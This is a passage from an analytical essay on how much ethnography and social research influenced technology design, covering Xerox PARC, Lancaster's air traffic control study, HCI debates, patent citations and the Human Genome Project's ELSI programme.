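The project went no further than a research prototype. M and the developers all wanted to load his documents into an early version of the product and let him try it, but the developers had deadlines and nobody could spare the time to prepare the trial version. Delays in another Xerox product had already forced the researchers to build their prototype on PARC's own research software, which ran on a type of workstation that the law firm did not use. As a result, the researchers couldn't study what would happen when M's colleagues searched the files without asking him. This mattered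 because much of the cabinet's value lay in M's advice about which agreement to copy.

At the law firm, the researchers were designing a system for the workers who catalogued documents for lawsuits. A senior lawyer called this a job for chimpanzees, but the researchers found that it took constant judgement, for instance to decide where one document ended and the next began in a box of loose pages. Then the firm's director of technology told them that management was considering sending the work to the Philippines, and asked them not to tell the supervisor of the office they were studying. They kept the secret, but checked their description of the work with her and presented it to the director. The office survived, at least for the time being. Blomberg and colleagues say only that they hope their presentation had some influence. The supervisor had meanwhile cut her costs by getting rid of a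 separate step for data entry, which could also explain why the office survived.

### Why the product staff disappeared

The group's next project was meant to fit more closely with Xerox's business. From 1996 the group worked with engineers at the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans), a major customer. The engineers were designing a bridge and kept their letters, permits and reports in ring binders. The researchers built an electronic version of the binders with a web interface, which could search scanned pages by visual features such as a signature or a letterhead. PARC filed patents on the search method in late 1997. By August 1999 about 2,000 documents were online.

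The researchers gave Caltrans their time and some equipment, and in return could follow the engineers around for two years. Neither side paid the other. Suchman recalls that some managers at Xerox thought Caltrans should have paid, and that it was a struggle to get the equipment for free.

Xerox's office products division hoped to use the technology in its networked copiers, and the researchers occasionally travelled to Rochester to present their work. Suchman describes a recurring pattern in which product staff become "tremendously excited", say that they have to work together, "and then they disappear". Some went back to urgent tasks. Others changed jobs in one of the company's many reorganisations, and the researchers had to start again with their replacements.

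Suchman says her group was always waiting for Xerox products that it wanted to build into its prototypes, and usually had to give up and find a workaround. Many people in industry instead blamed ethnography for being slow. Suchman also puts some of the blame on research laboratories. PARC did not reward its researchers for the dull work of making a prototype reliable, and its scientists traditionally designed for themselves, which gave them little reason to leave the building.

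This suggests a limit to what the computer scientists in the group could achieve. They closed the gap between anthropology and engineering, and the group produced software that customers used, but a gap remained between the research laboratory and the product divisions, which had their own schedules and managers. Suchman proposed that Xerox let researchers maintain long-term relationships with a few customers, so that product teams could draw at any time on what the researchers learned. In 1999 she was pessimistic. Researchers at PARC were under growing pressure to work out how their ideas would make money, and someone had told her she was resistant to change.

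*Work practice and technology* (Suchman, 2011) includes the speech that Suchman gave to open the group's farewell symposium, held as its members prepared to disband in 2000. More than a hundred people came, some from as far away as Japan and Australia, so the group had clearly won a following among researchers.

### PARC's more favourable account

Szymanski and Whalen report in *Work Practice Analysis at Xerox* that social research grew over the same years, spreading from PARC to Xerox laboratories in Cambridge, Grenoble and near Rochester, where one group took over the name Work Practice and Technology. Both worked in the tradition they describe, and they are introducing a volume of its results. They write that business units began to ask for researchers to join their work with clients. The researchers also trained Xerox's consultants to do simple studies themselves, and later trained engineers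 from Fujitsu.

The two accounts are compatible. Szymanski and Whalen mention that from about 1999 the studies at PARC became more applied and more closely tied to design. Suchman regretted much the same change. She had wanted room to question the company's aims, and she says this room shrank just as PARC officially embraced the study of work practice. Laboratory meetings dwelt on the share price, while criticism of the financial markets was treated as naive or ungrateful. An organisation can employ more social scientists while giving them less freedom, and the number of laboratories and training courses is a poor measure of how many technical decisions social scientists changed.

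The favourable account has one strong example. Julian Orr, a technician who became an anthropologist, studied the people who repaired Xerox's copiers. He found that they relied heavily on knowledge that wasn't in the manuals, and passed it on in stories over lunch or where they collected parts. In 1992 he started a trial in Denver that gave technicians two-way radios so they could swap advice from anywhere. By 1998 all of Xerox's service staff in the United States had radios or mobile phones.

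His work also helped inspire Eureka, a database of repair tips that technicians wrote. A technician sent in a tip, a team of validators checked it, and it went online with its author's name. Eureka began on a large scale in France in 1995, and MIT Technology Review reports that it saved 5 to 10 per cent of parts and labour there. By the end of 1997, about a fifth of the French technicians had contributed a validated tip. Xerox extended the system to 1,500 staff in Canada and began to introduce it to 12,000 in the United States.

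Eureka belongs near the top of the scale, because Xerox took on a new kind of project and trusted its technicians to write part of their own manual. It is less certain who deserves the credit. Szymanski and Whalen attribute the discovery behind Eureka to Olivier Raiman, a computer scientist at PARC who led the project, and do not mention Orr in that connection. But Orr had described the technicians' storytelling before Eureka existed, so it seems likely that both men contributed.

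Eureka had two advantages over the law firm and Caltrans projects. Its users were Xerox's own employees, so the company did not have to turn the idea into a product and sell it. Xerox's service managers also already tracked parts and hours of labour, so they could see the savings in their own accounts, much as NYNEX could calculate what a second of an operator's time cost.

### Paper strips at London's air traffic control centre

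While Suchman's group was taking shape, sociologists and computer scientists at Lancaster University in England began a joint project on air traffic control. The sociologists did not work for the organisation they studied, and the computer scientists had a prototype to build. *From ethnographic record to system design* (Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, 1992) gives the sociologists' account of the project, and Ian Sommerville and the other computer scientists wrote a companion paper.

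Controllers at the London centre, at West Drayton near Heathrow, used both radar screens and flight progress strips. Each strip was a narrow piece of paper about eight inches long, printed with an aircraft's call sign, type, route, height and expected time at a point on its route. The strips sat in plastic holders on a rack in front of the controller, grouped by that point and ordered by time. When the controller told a pilot to climb, she wrote the new height on the strip, then crossed it off when the pilot had reached it. If two flights seemed likely to get too close, she could push their strips out of line as a reminder.

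The computer scientists wanted to design an electronic display to replace the paper strips. Normally, they would have started with a task analysis, which breaks each person's job into goals and steps. An analyst would have recorded that controllers read the strips, write on them and put them in order. Sorting strips by time is an obvious task to automate.

The sociologists spent long periods among the controllers and saw other uses for the strips. Anyone standing nearby could read the rack at a glance. A colleague could see that a controller was getting busy and offer help before she asked, and someone taking over at the end of a shift could see what instructions each pilot had received. The controllers constantly monitored one another's work, but this was nobody's assigned task, so a list of individual tasks would have missed it. The chore of ordering the strips was useful too, because a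 controller placing a new strip had to look at the flights on either side of it and would then notice if two of them might conflict.

### The engineers' four questions

A sociologist spent time at the centre, then returned to Lancaster, where the computer scientists questioned him about what he had seen. Their questions gave him things to look for on his next visit. Meanwhile, the computer scientists built parts of the prototype, which gave the team something definite to discuss. The sociologist often stood in for the controllers at these debriefings because they were at work.

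The computer scientists wanted answers to four questions:

- Which features of the paper system are unimportant, so that the new system can do without them?
- Which activities matter only because the controllers have no computer to help them?
- Which features must the new system reproduce exactly?
- Which activities could the new system support in a different way?

These are reasonable questions for a software engineer, who has to decide what to put in the program. The sociologists found them very hard to answer. They had set out to describe how the work fitted together, and a small habit such as pushing a strip out of line mattered because of everything around it. They had no method for deciding which parts were unimportant, and in air traffic control a wrong answer could be dangerous. Two of the questions also depended on what a computer could do in place of the paper, which nobody could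 learn by watching people use paper.

Hughes and colleagues describe the debriefings as translation in both directions, and they warn that ethnographers can mediate between users and designers only up to a point. One reason is that new technology creates conflicts of interest. A controller, her manager and an engineer may want different things from a new system, as the workers and managers at the law firm did, and a sociologist who describes their work to designers cannot speak for all of them.

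The debriefings changed the design. The computer scientists had expected the new system to sort the strips automatically, which would have saved the controllers work. After hearing how sorting the strips by hand helped the controllers pay attention, they kept manual ordering in the prototype. The evidence for this comes from both the sociologists and the computer scientists, who jointly wrote *Ethnographically-Informed Systems Design for Air Traffic Control* (1992), which presents the fieldwork as leading to conclusions that went against conventional thinking in design.

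The order of a list is a small detail in the code, but the team reversed a choice that engineers would normally have made without thinking, because of a finding that made the program look less advanced. The reversal therefore belongs on the fourth level of the scale, a changed decision, like the alarm in the invented hospital example. The evidence is better than for most of what happened at Xerox, since we know what the team originally intended and why they dropped it. But much less depended on the decision, because the computer scientists were building a research prototype and didn't have to overrule sales staff or risk missing a launch date.

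### What happened to the strips

The prototype did not go into service, and London's controllers kept using paper strips through the 1990s. They still used them in 2002, when control of en-route aircraft over England and Wales moved from West Drayton to a new centre at Swanwick in Hampshire. A system called iFACTS replaced their strips with electronic displays in 2011. Controllers who handle approaches to London's airports stopped using paper several years later.

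Swanwick opened about six years late because of software problems, and caution and cost are enough to explain why paper strips stayed in use after the move, so the long delay in replacing them does not prove the sociologists right about paper. iFACTS also does not resemble the Lancaster prototype. It calculates where each aircraft will be up to 18 minutes ahead and warns the controller of possible conflicts, which controllers at West Drayton had looked for themselves as they put the strips in order. The new system therefore does part of the job that manual ordering did, by a method that fieldwork on paper strips could not have evaluated. Its designers quite possibly knew of the Lancaster research, which became well known in their field, but a shared concern with conflicts is not evidence that they did.

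Experiments in the United States also raised doubts about how much controllers needed the strips. In the mid-1990s Albright, Truitt and colleagues, working with the Federal Aviation Administration, asked controllers to handle simulated traffic without them. The controllers performed about as well as before, making up for the missing strips by calling up flight plans on the computer more often and looking at the radar for longer.

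## How much field research reaches finished computer systems, and what is lost on the way?

While Suchman's group and the Lancaster sociologists were at work, fieldwork became a standard method in HCI. In *Of Ethnography, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, John Hughes, one of the Lancaster team, listed system designers' acceptance of ethnography among the surprising developments of the previous decade. Dourish, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argues in *Implications for Design* (2006) that two movements brought ethnography into HCI. Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), who study software that groups use together, needed to find out how groups organise what they do. Scandinavian designers who worked with trade unions wanted the workers' own view of their jobs. Dourish thinks it more accurate to say that HCI adopted some ethnographers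 than that it adopted ethnography.

Other researchers soon wanted similar results in less time. Contextual Inquiry is a set of tools for interviewing users and organising what is learned, meant for designers who lack the training and time for ethnography. Cultural probes are packages of questionnaires and exercises that people complete on their own, and designers use the replies for inspiration. Dourish considers both methods legitimate but argues that they are not quicker versions of ethnography, because they leave out the analysis.

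Any visitor to London's air traffic control centre could have reported that controllers sorted their paper strips by hand, but explaining why a computer should not do it for them took analysis. The sociologist Graham Button calls fieldwork without this kind of explanation "scenic fieldwork", which Dourish sums up as "I went there and this is what I saw".

### Did designers need ethnography?

Designers had good reasons for wanting only the report. Bob Anderson of Rank Xerox's research centre in Cambridge, England, set them out in *Representations and Requirements* (1994). Designers were unhappy with the usual methods for listing a system's requirements, the things it must do, because those methods missed the know-how and working relationships that determine whether people can use a system. They hoped ethnography would supply the missing facts.

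Anderson replied that designers could get those facts without ethnography. They could visit workplaces and learn how people did their jobs with "minimal competency in interactive skills, a willingness to spend time", and some patience. He argued that ethnography in the social sciences is a way of analysing and writing about what the fieldworker saw, often by comparing something familiar with something that seems quite unlike it. He thought this kind of analysis might even get in the way of what designers were trying to do.

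Anderson gave an example for those willing to try it anyway. Wendy Mackay had studied how people in a research laboratory shared files that customised their software. Programmers wrote most of the files, and people with some technical knowledge, whom Mackay called translators, passed them on to colleagues who lacked the skill or time to write their own. Anderson compared this with marriage among the Bororo of the Amazon, as the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had analysed it. Families gave women in marriage and expected something of value in return eventually, though not necessarily from the family that received the gift. If sharing files is also a kind of gift-giving, designers might want to resist tools that measure each exchange and charge for it.

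The comparison with the Bororo is ingenious, but it seems to give designers nothing that Mackay had not already supplied. Her translators said that they liked helping people, which is enough to explain why they didn't charge for it. Anderson left designers to decide what to do with the idea.

Another of his examples shows the value of patient observation more than the value of theory. Button and Wes Sharrock watched programmers write code with many nested brackets. The editing software flashed matching pairs, yet even skilled programmers sometimes put a little finger on the left bracket on the screen and moved a thumb around to find the right one. A visitor with no training in sociology could have seen this, and a designer could have used it to improve the editor.

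Published fieldwork seldom gave designers specific guidance. In *What Are Workplace Studies For?*, Plowman, Rogers and Ramage (1995) reviewed 75 papers from CSCW and sorted them by the phase of design each could inform. They found a "paucity of papers detailing specific design guidelines". Fieldworkers were under pressure to explain a workplace and recommend a design in the same paper, and these aims conflicted. Plowman and colleagues advised fieldworkers to keep talking to designers rather than force design implications out of their material.

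This survey measured how much advice researchers published, not how much fieldwork reached finished systems. Published guidelines might have no effect on a system, and a sociologist might persuade a design team in conversation without ever writing a guideline.

### The dispute over "implications for design"

By 2006 many researchers were supplying the advice that Plowman and colleagues had found missing. Papers reporting fieldwork at CHI, the main HCI conference, typically ended with a section called "Implications for Design". Dourish reported that papers without one got worse reviews, though he admitted his evidence was informal. A typical reviewer would find a study very interesting but complain that they didn't understand what it implied for design.

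Dourish objected that this made designers the gatekeepers of research about people. A study counted only if it helped them build something, even when its most useful conclusion was that nobody should build it. He also thought the closing list drew attention away from the analysis, which was often the real achievement. He did not object to design advice itself, and he cited the Lancaster project as an example of close ties between fieldwork and design working well. But he also cited the CSCW researcher Kjeld Schmidt's view that the most influential workplace studies were those that were not tied to a particular design.

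In *Responsibilities and Implications* (2007), Dourish answered readers who had taken him to mean that ethnography was no use to designers. He argued that even studies that never mention computers could be useful, and gave the example of emotion. Computer scientists were trying to build systems that would detect a user's stress and respond to it, treating emotion as a private state that a machine could read. The anthropologist Catherine Lutz had described a different view on the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk, where people valued *song*, or justifiable anger, because it discouraged antisocial behaviour, and warned children not to provoke it. Lutz argued that people rely on shared cultural ideas even to recognise what they feel. A designer persuaded by this might build something that helps people express emotion to one another instead of trying to measure an inner state. Dourish and several colleagues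 described a system of this kind, called Affector.

He also argued that an analysis of how people understand emotion or place can stay useful through several generations of devices, whereas design advice from a study published in 1985 would tell us little about mobile phones.

These examples show that anthropology can lead to a design, but not that designers would make the connection unprompted, because Dourish co-wrote the papers on both Affector and his other main example, a system for sharing music on the London Underground. He also described the effects of analysis as more diffuse than those of a list of features. That may well be true, and Weiss believed much the same about social research in government, but such effects are very difficult to test for.

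Some of the opposition came from other ethnographers. In *Ethnography considered harmful*, Crabtree, Rodden and colleagues (2009) criticised newer approaches that had appeared as computers spread beyond the workplace. They thought these approaches offered cultural interpretations and critiques of design itself in place of close studies of what people do, and they wanted designers to understand the difference and its practical consequences. According to a reader's summary, *Do we need new ethnographic methods?* (2009), they thought the older methods still worked outside offices. A blogger at GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, called the debate over the paper the most entertaining event in 16 years of attending CHI.

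Crabtree and colleagues had a point about accountability. If a sociologist reports that air traffic controllers notice conflicts while they sort flight strips, an engineer can go and watch, or ask a controller. The engineer would find it much harder to check whether sharing a file resembles a Bororo marriage.

Practitioners had a more basic complaint that a project cannot use findings nobody can build from. *Experience Models* (2006), a paper from a conference for ethnographers in industry, describes how understanding is lost during a project. Ethnographers write long, dense descriptions that designers find difficult to use. If the two groups rely on conversation instead, they tend to seize on single solutions as they come up, without comparing them with alternatives. Then the people who will plan, build and sell the product join the project, and each group passes a more garbled version of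 the findings to the next.

The paper's remedy is a diagram simple enough to draw on a whiteboard in a few seconds. Researchers working for a financial services company found that its customers distinguished between real money, play money and foundational money, and paid more attention to investments they regarded as real. A diagram of these distinctions gave the team ideas for playful ways to learn about investing, where the company might otherwise have supplied more information. A maker of household cleaning products was still using its own diagram seven years after the research. These reports come from someone whose consultancy offered this kind of work, so we should be as cautious about them as about any supplier's success stories. But if they are right, a piece of analysis lasted, as Dourish would have predicted, and it lasted because somebody had put it in a form others could use.

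Dourish seems to be right that a closing list of implications is a bad test of fieldwork, because advice is easy to give and reviewers cannot tell whether any engineer will follow it. But the practitioners are right that projects need recommendations, since people have to make decisions by a deadline. The Lancaster engineers did not need a list because they could question the sociologist. Most readers of a conference paper cannot, and the list may be all they take from the fieldwork.

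### A computer system for migraine patients

Even when an ethnographer works inside the team, much of her research may not reach the finished system. In the early 1990s the anthropologist Diana Forsythe worked in the computer science department of the University of Pittsburgh on a program to explain migraine to patients. *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995), which Forsythe co-wrote, describes the project from the builders' side.

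Before an appointment, the program asked the patient about symptoms, past drugs and allergies, and printed a summary for the doctor. After the appointment, the doctor or a nurse typed in the diagnosis and the prescription, and the program produced an information sheet in everyday language. The patient could select parts of the sheet and ask for more information. The team hoped this would make up for how little patients learn from their doctors. They cited an earlier study of 21 consultations, in which doctors asked 91 per cent of the 771 questions recorded.

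The fieldwork was extensive for a software project. The researchers spent 70 hours at seven sites observing appointments with 78 patients, 29 of whom had headaches, and recorded 36 of the appointments. They also interviewed 12 people with migraine outside the clinic, for about an hour each, to find out what patients were not telling their doctors.

Buchanan and colleagues had expected patients to want textbook information about the physiology of migraine and the side effects of drugs, and neurologists had told them the same. The people they interviewed had other concerns, and some feared that their headaches came from a fatal condition. The information sheet therefore dealt with this fear before it explained how to take the medicine. We know what the team originally assumed, and they name the fieldwork as the reason for the change, so this is good evidence that the fieldwork influenced a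 detail of the program.

Forsythe later wrote a much less favourable account on her own, *New Bottles, Old Wine* (1996). She argued that the program still mostly presented migraine as doctors saw it, and might reinforce the imbalance between doctors and patients that it was supposed to reduce. In her view, the builders had assumed from the start that the problem was patients' lack of medical information, and they treated what doctors knew as fact while giving little room to what patients had learned from living with migraine.

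Several details in the builders' own paper support her. The stated aim was to make better use of doctors' time. The text of the information sheet drew on the fieldwork, but also on samples written by the team's doctor and on leaflets from local hospitals and clinics. The program composed its explanations from a store of medical knowledge covering triggers, symptoms, treatments and side effects. A question about how to persuade an employer that migraine is a real illness does not fit easily into such a store. The team had also built a prototype before it finished analysing the transcripts, so much of the analysis came too late to affect the kind of program it built.

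The builders had some reason to be selective, because a program that gives medical advice has to be accurate, and it would be irresponsible to include patients' theories about drugs without a doctor's approval. Forsythe, as an anthropologist, also had a professional interest in the idea that engineers overlook fieldwork. But she was criticising a project she had helped to run, which makes her account more credible than an outsider's. She did not claim that her colleagues were hostile. They had paid for the fieldwork, praised it in print and used some of it, but they kept only the findings that fitted the program they had already decided to build.

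### What patents record

HCI researchers disagree about the size of what they call the research-practice gap, the distance between their papers and the products people use. Some point to windows, menus and touchscreens as proof that research has transformed the industry. Others complain that nothing they publish reaches a product. In interviews, designers have said that academic papers are hard to find, read and act on.

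Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*, used patents to try to measure the gap. Applicants for United States patents have to disclose relevant earlier work, including academic papers. Cao and colleagues searched the patents' reference lists for 23,432 papers published at four leading HCI conferences between 1980 and 2018, and found 69,900 citations in 30,660 patents.

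Patents had cited 20.1 per cent of the papers at least once. For papers published before about 2005, which have had more time to attract citations, the figure was roughly 30 to 50 per cent. HCI compares well with other fields:

| Papers | Share cited by patents | Average age when cited |
|---|---|---|
| Four leading HCI conferences | 20.1% | 10.5 years |
| Leading computer vision conferences | 25% | 10 years |
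| Leading language processing conferences | 11% | 13 years |
| Leading general AI conferences | 5% | 17 years |
| All science | 1.5% | 14.4 years |

Comparison with the last row makes HCI look better than it should, because that row covers every kind of journal and the others cover only leading conferences. When Cao and colleagues widened their sample to 20 HCI conferences, HCI's share fell to 13.4 per cent, which is still high.

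The 10.5-year delay is the time between a paper's publication and the patent that cites it, and it has grown since the 1990s. Academic citations of a paper peak after 5.7 years on average, while the first patent citation comes after 7.5 years, when academic interest has usually started to decline. A 1985 paper on a tablet that could sense several fingers at once has the most patent citations in the collection, 708, and its idea took about 22 years to become a commercial product.

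These averages combine kinds of research that patents cite at very different rates. Cao and colleagues used a program to sort the papers into topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. Work on interactive systems was more common among papers that patents cited, and inventors also drew heavily on new input techniques, such as touch and gestures. Theory and studies of social life were more common among papers that no patent had cited. Cao and colleagues do not give a citation rate for each topic, but their conference totals allow a rough comparison. Papers from UIST, a conference devoted to new interface technology, averaged about 9.8 patent citations each, compared with about 1.9 for papers from CSCW, the conference where many of the workplace studies appeared.

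Even so, two of the ten CSCW papers that patents cited most were studies of people. One was about why people write blogs and had 121 citations, and the other was about how office workers used instant messaging and had 90. The other eight were mainly about systems, such as a program that recommended news articles.

A patent citation is only weak evidence that research changed anything. Lawyers and patent examiners add some of the references. In a survey cited by Cao and colleagues, 36 inventors considered 44 per cent of the scientific references in their patents important and 34 per cent only background. Many patents never lead to a product, and few earn back what they cost. A citation therefore shows that someone involved with the patent knew of a paper or thought it relevant, which is nearer the bottom of the five-level scale than the top.

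Patents also miss most of what field research could contribute. Nobody can patent a decision to leave paper strips in manual order, to reassure migraine patients before telling them how to take their pills, or not to build something at all. When Suchman's group worked with the California highway engineers, PARC filed patents on the method for searching scanned pages, but not on what the anthropologists had learned about how engineers keep their files. The low figures for social research are consistent with it having little influence, but also with it having a good deal of influence on decisions that no patent records.

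The patent data are more informative about who carries research into industry. Patents had cited 65 per cent of Xerox's papers and 36 per cent of Microsoft's, compared with 27 per cent of those from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The difference shrinks when Cao and colleagues exclude patents whose inventors cited their own research. Inventors also used their own work much sooner. In 2018, patents cited other people's papers an average of more than 14 years after publication, compared with about six years for the inventors' own papers.

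## Who controlled the Human Genome Project's ethics programme?

The Human Genome Project mostly kept its critics and advisers outside the laboratory, whereas Xerox and NYNEX employed social scientists and the Lancaster sociologists shared a project with the software's developers. The genome project's American funders gave most of the money they set aside for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) as grants to university scholars, many of them ethicists and lawyers. A small advisory group helped choose the topics. The programme embedded neither the scholars nor the advisers in the teams that mapped and sequenced DNA.

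### A reporter's question

In October 1988 James Watson, who had discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, became head of the genome project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American government funder of medical research. Eric Juengst, a philosopher who ran the NIH's ELSI programme from 1990 to 1994, writes in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that a reporter's question at a press conference prompted Watson to commit 3 to 5 per cent of the project's budget to studying its effects on society. Cook-Deegan (1994) adds in *A New Social Contract*, a chapter of a history of the project, that Watson had not consulted anyone else at the NIH.

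Two official planning studies had already discussed the danger that employers and insurers would reject people because of their genes. Everyone involved knew the history of eugenics, which had led American states to sterilise people by force and had helped to inspire the Holocaust. But nobody had suggested that the project should pay for research on these dangers. Juengst says that Congress did not impose the idea, contrary to common belief, and that the members who controlled the NIH's budget were as surprised and sceptical as the scientists.

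Some of Watson's colleagues thought the ethics programme was a waste of money. At a briefing in 1990, a senior NIH official asked him why he wanted to subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". When Watson replied that the cat was already out of the bag because the public was worried, the official asked, "Why put the cat on TV?"

### How Congress secured the money

The genome project had a second American sponsor, the Department of Energy, whose interest in genetics came from its research on the effects of radiation. The department had made no promise like the NIH's. On 9 November 1989, Senator Al Gore of Tennessee held a hearing on the project's social implications. According to Cook-Deegan, Gore interrupted a department official who was reading out a statement and asked whether the department had committed money, as the NIH had. He told the official that a set-aside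 "will be a signal of whether you are really taken seriously".

At a meeting the next month, the director of the department's genome work was still unsure whether it would pay for ethics, and Watson warned, "If you don't, Congress will chop your head off." The department agreed to contribute 3 per cent of its genome budget and started its own grants programme, which focused on privacy, the fair use of genetic information and public education.

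The NIH at first spent 3 per cent of its genome budget on the ethics programme, and 5 per cent by 1992. In 1993 Congress required the NIH's genome centre to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on proposals about the project's "ethical and legal issues", including patents. The clause left out the word "social", but the NIH kept funding social research.

The law made the programme's money much safer than the budgets of the anthropologists at PARC, who depended on Xerox's managers. Later directors of the genome centre could not save money by closing the programme. But the law did not specify who should choose the topics or require anyone to act on the results.

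### Grants and an advisory group

The first call for grant applications, in March 1989, listed five very general questions, such as what could be learned from precedents and how to involve the public. Most early applicants proposed conferences to discuss everything at once. The advisory group met that September and then helped replace the questions with nine topics, ranging from insurance and employment to whether genetics should change ideas of free will.

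Scholars who wanted grants proposed studies, and NIH staff recruited bioethicists, lawyers, theologians, psychologists and geneticists, among others, to review them. The genome centre's advisory council then carried out a second review. Scholars who received grants could publish what they liked.

*The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program* (Hanna 1995), a policy consultant's critical assessment, describes the first grantees as a narrow group. Nearly $900,000 went to eight white men at universities and policy institutes, all specialists in genetics and ethics. Later awards covered a wider range of topics. A grant of $969,513 paid for work on ethical and legal issues in the spread of genetic tests, and one of $518,097 paid for a study of insurance. Smaller grants funded research on theology and on heredity in American popular culture. Most of the grants that Hanna lists as typical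 concern ethics, law or policy.

The advisory group, known as the ELSI working group, also drew its members from several fields. Its first chair, Nancy Wexler, was a clinical psychologist who had become a leader in the search for the gene for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that had killed her mother. Other early members included a law professor, a bioethicist, two medical geneticists, and Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist who doubted the value of the genome project. Cook-Deegan, a physician who had worked on genetics policy for Congress, was also a member.

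The working group had a weak legal position. Its members, apart from Wexler, were temporary consultants whom the genome centre's director could dismiss at any time. Juengst notes that, under the law on federal advisory committees, the group did not exist between meetings. It had no research staff until after 1993. Grantees, including some of the group's own members, did most of the research for its projects.

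### Could grantees criticise the project?

Many people doubted that scholars could judge the genome project fairly while it paid them. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a campaign group, decided not to apply for grants so that it could protect its independence. Juengst replied that outside grants gave scholars as much protection as anyone with public funding could have. The scholars proposed their own topics, other experts reviewed the proposals, and the NIH did not control what the scholars wrote.

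He gives several examples of grantees who began studying the project itself. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner first studied how the project affected small biology laboratories, then wrote about how its leaders set priorities, including in the ELSI programme. Dorothy Nelkin analysed the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work. After one review meeting, a geneticist remarked that this was the only federal science programme he had seen that "feeds the dogs that bite it".

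The protection failed at least once. The NIH cancelled a conference on genetics and crime after reviewers had approved the grant, then had to reinstate it after a national controversy. Juengst reasonably takes the outcry as a sign that the system usually worked, but the NIH had given way to political pressure on the kind of subject where independence was most useful.

A more lasting limit was the programme's purpose, which was to study how scientists should carry out the genome project responsibly, on the assumption that it should go ahead. Two early grantees, George Annas and Sherman Elias, reported that participants in a workshop on research priorities did not rate the question of whether the project should go ahead at all. Annas and Elias thought this was proper, because the project was the wrong body to fund an independent judgement of its own value. At the workshop, the geneticist Eric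 Lander joked that the project was more likely to distort research in bioethics than in molecular biology. Cook-Deegan agreed that it had done so, writing that work in ethics had followed the money.

The working group's priorities, though important, also required no change in how scientists mapped or sequenced the genome. In 1990 its members and other advisers chose four: the introduction of genetic tests into medicine, the privacy of genetic information, discrimination, and education. In Hanna's view, the group neglected problems within science itself, such as conflicts of interest. It also overlooked patents. Cook-Deegan's explanation is that its members thought other staff at the genome centre were handling them. A dispute over patenting fragments of genes soon contributed to Watson's resignation.

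### What did Watson intend?

Watson's supporters believed he was sincere when he said that scientists should anticipate the harm their work might do. In the early 1970s, when most prominent scientists opposed a national commission on the ethics of medical research, he was already among the few who supported public debate on technologies such as cloning. People who worked with him on the genome project told Hanna that he sincerely believed these questions were too important to leave to scientists. He wanted Beckwith in the working group despite Beckwith's doubts, and he urged the group to be more active.

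Others saw the set-aside as a political concession that secured the other 95 per cent of the budget. Hanna reports that some observers called it an "unavoidable political tax" that a shrewd Watson accepted so that he could get on with the science. His remark about Congress chopping off heads shows how well he understood the politics. The first two explanations are compatible, and Juengst, who wrote about the programme with Watson, accepted both. He thought the policy showed, at its best, a willingness to look beyond the laboratory and, at its crassest, scientists' enlightened self-interest, since laws against genetic discrimination would make people less afraid of genetic research.

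The harshest account comes from Lori Andrews, a law professor who became chair of the working group in 1995. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) repeats her account of what Watson said at a meeting on genetics policy. According to Andrews, he said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done" and would get things wrong if it did act, and that he had wanted Shirley Temple Black, the former child film star and diplomat, to lead it.

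The only source for this is Andrews, who published it after resigning in a dispute with Watson's successor. Watson may have said it, and he may have been joking. The remark fits badly with what he did. Wexler was an energetic scientist and campaigner, and under her the group persuaded a reluctant NIH to fund trials of screening for carriers of cystic fibrosis. Juengst says that Watson himself urged the group to take on policy. Watson did create a body with no power to make anyone follow its advice, but that could easily have happened without a plot, since he had announced the programme before anyone had designed it. Jean McEwen, a later director of the programme, says in Benowitz (2014), *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment*, that it was launched "almost as an afterthought".

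### Pressure to produce policy

Congress soon wanted more than academic research. At a budget hearing in 1990, David Obey, a congressman from Wisconsin, told Watson it might be best to delay genome research until genetic information was better protected. Obey's committee then instructed the NIH to produce policy options. Cook-Deegan says this settled an argument within the working group in favour of the members who wanted the group to be more active. It set up a task force on insurance, and the Department of Energy paid for a model privacy law.

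The new role annoyed people on both sides. Some genome scientists thought the group was losing touch with their work. Its insurance task force argued for universal health coverage while Hillary Clinton was leading the White House's health reform plans. Juengst quotes a frustrated scientist who said "let Hillary pay for it" because they thought the genome project should not be funding such work.

Critics in Congress thought the programme was too weak to make policy. In 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that it had no process for turning research into recommendations, and called for a separate advisory commission. Hanna agreed, arguing that the programme had "no authority to affect policy" and no clear way to get its findings to policymakers. Its grantees wrote for academic journals, which few officials read. She also thought a few experts could not represent the insurers,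 workers, patients and disabled people whom a policy would affect.

Francis Collins, a geneticist who had helped search for a gene for inherited breast cancer, took over the genome centre in 1993. He felt personally responsible for the risk that women who carried such a gene would suffer discrimination, and he wanted practical results. That December he told the working group to become a more effective policy body. He gave it two professional staff, whom he paid from the budget of his own new laboratories, and added more clinicians, members of the public and genome scientists.

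Juengst, who left in 1994, thought this was a mistake. He wanted the programme to be an "un-commission", a network of independent scholars who could take up problems wherever they arose. He thought a central committee would attract attention and money that should go to the network, and that people would blame it for failing to solve problems it had no power to solve. He also reported that staff were having to spend longer defending historical and philosophical projects that reviewers had already approved. If so, the centre's priorities were beginning to affect which research received money, even though grantees were still free to publish their conclusions.

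### The dispute of 1996

In early 1996 Collins vetoed the working group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, the study of how genes affect traits such as intelligence and aggression. Andrews resigned as chair in February. She accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. She also said Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without letting existing members nominate or vote on the person.

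The sociologist Troy Duster, who had written a book on genetics and the return of eugenic ideas, replaced her temporarily. He demanded that the group become independent of the genome centre. Scientists were learning to diagnose diseases much faster than doctors were learning to treat them. So Duster thought it absurd to spend 95 per cent of the budget on the science and 5 per cent on its consequences, and asked, "What about 50:50?"

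Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission". He was legally right, which weakened the group's position. Congress and the NIH had been asking it to act like a commission since 1990, but it was still a panel advising the official who ran the genome project.

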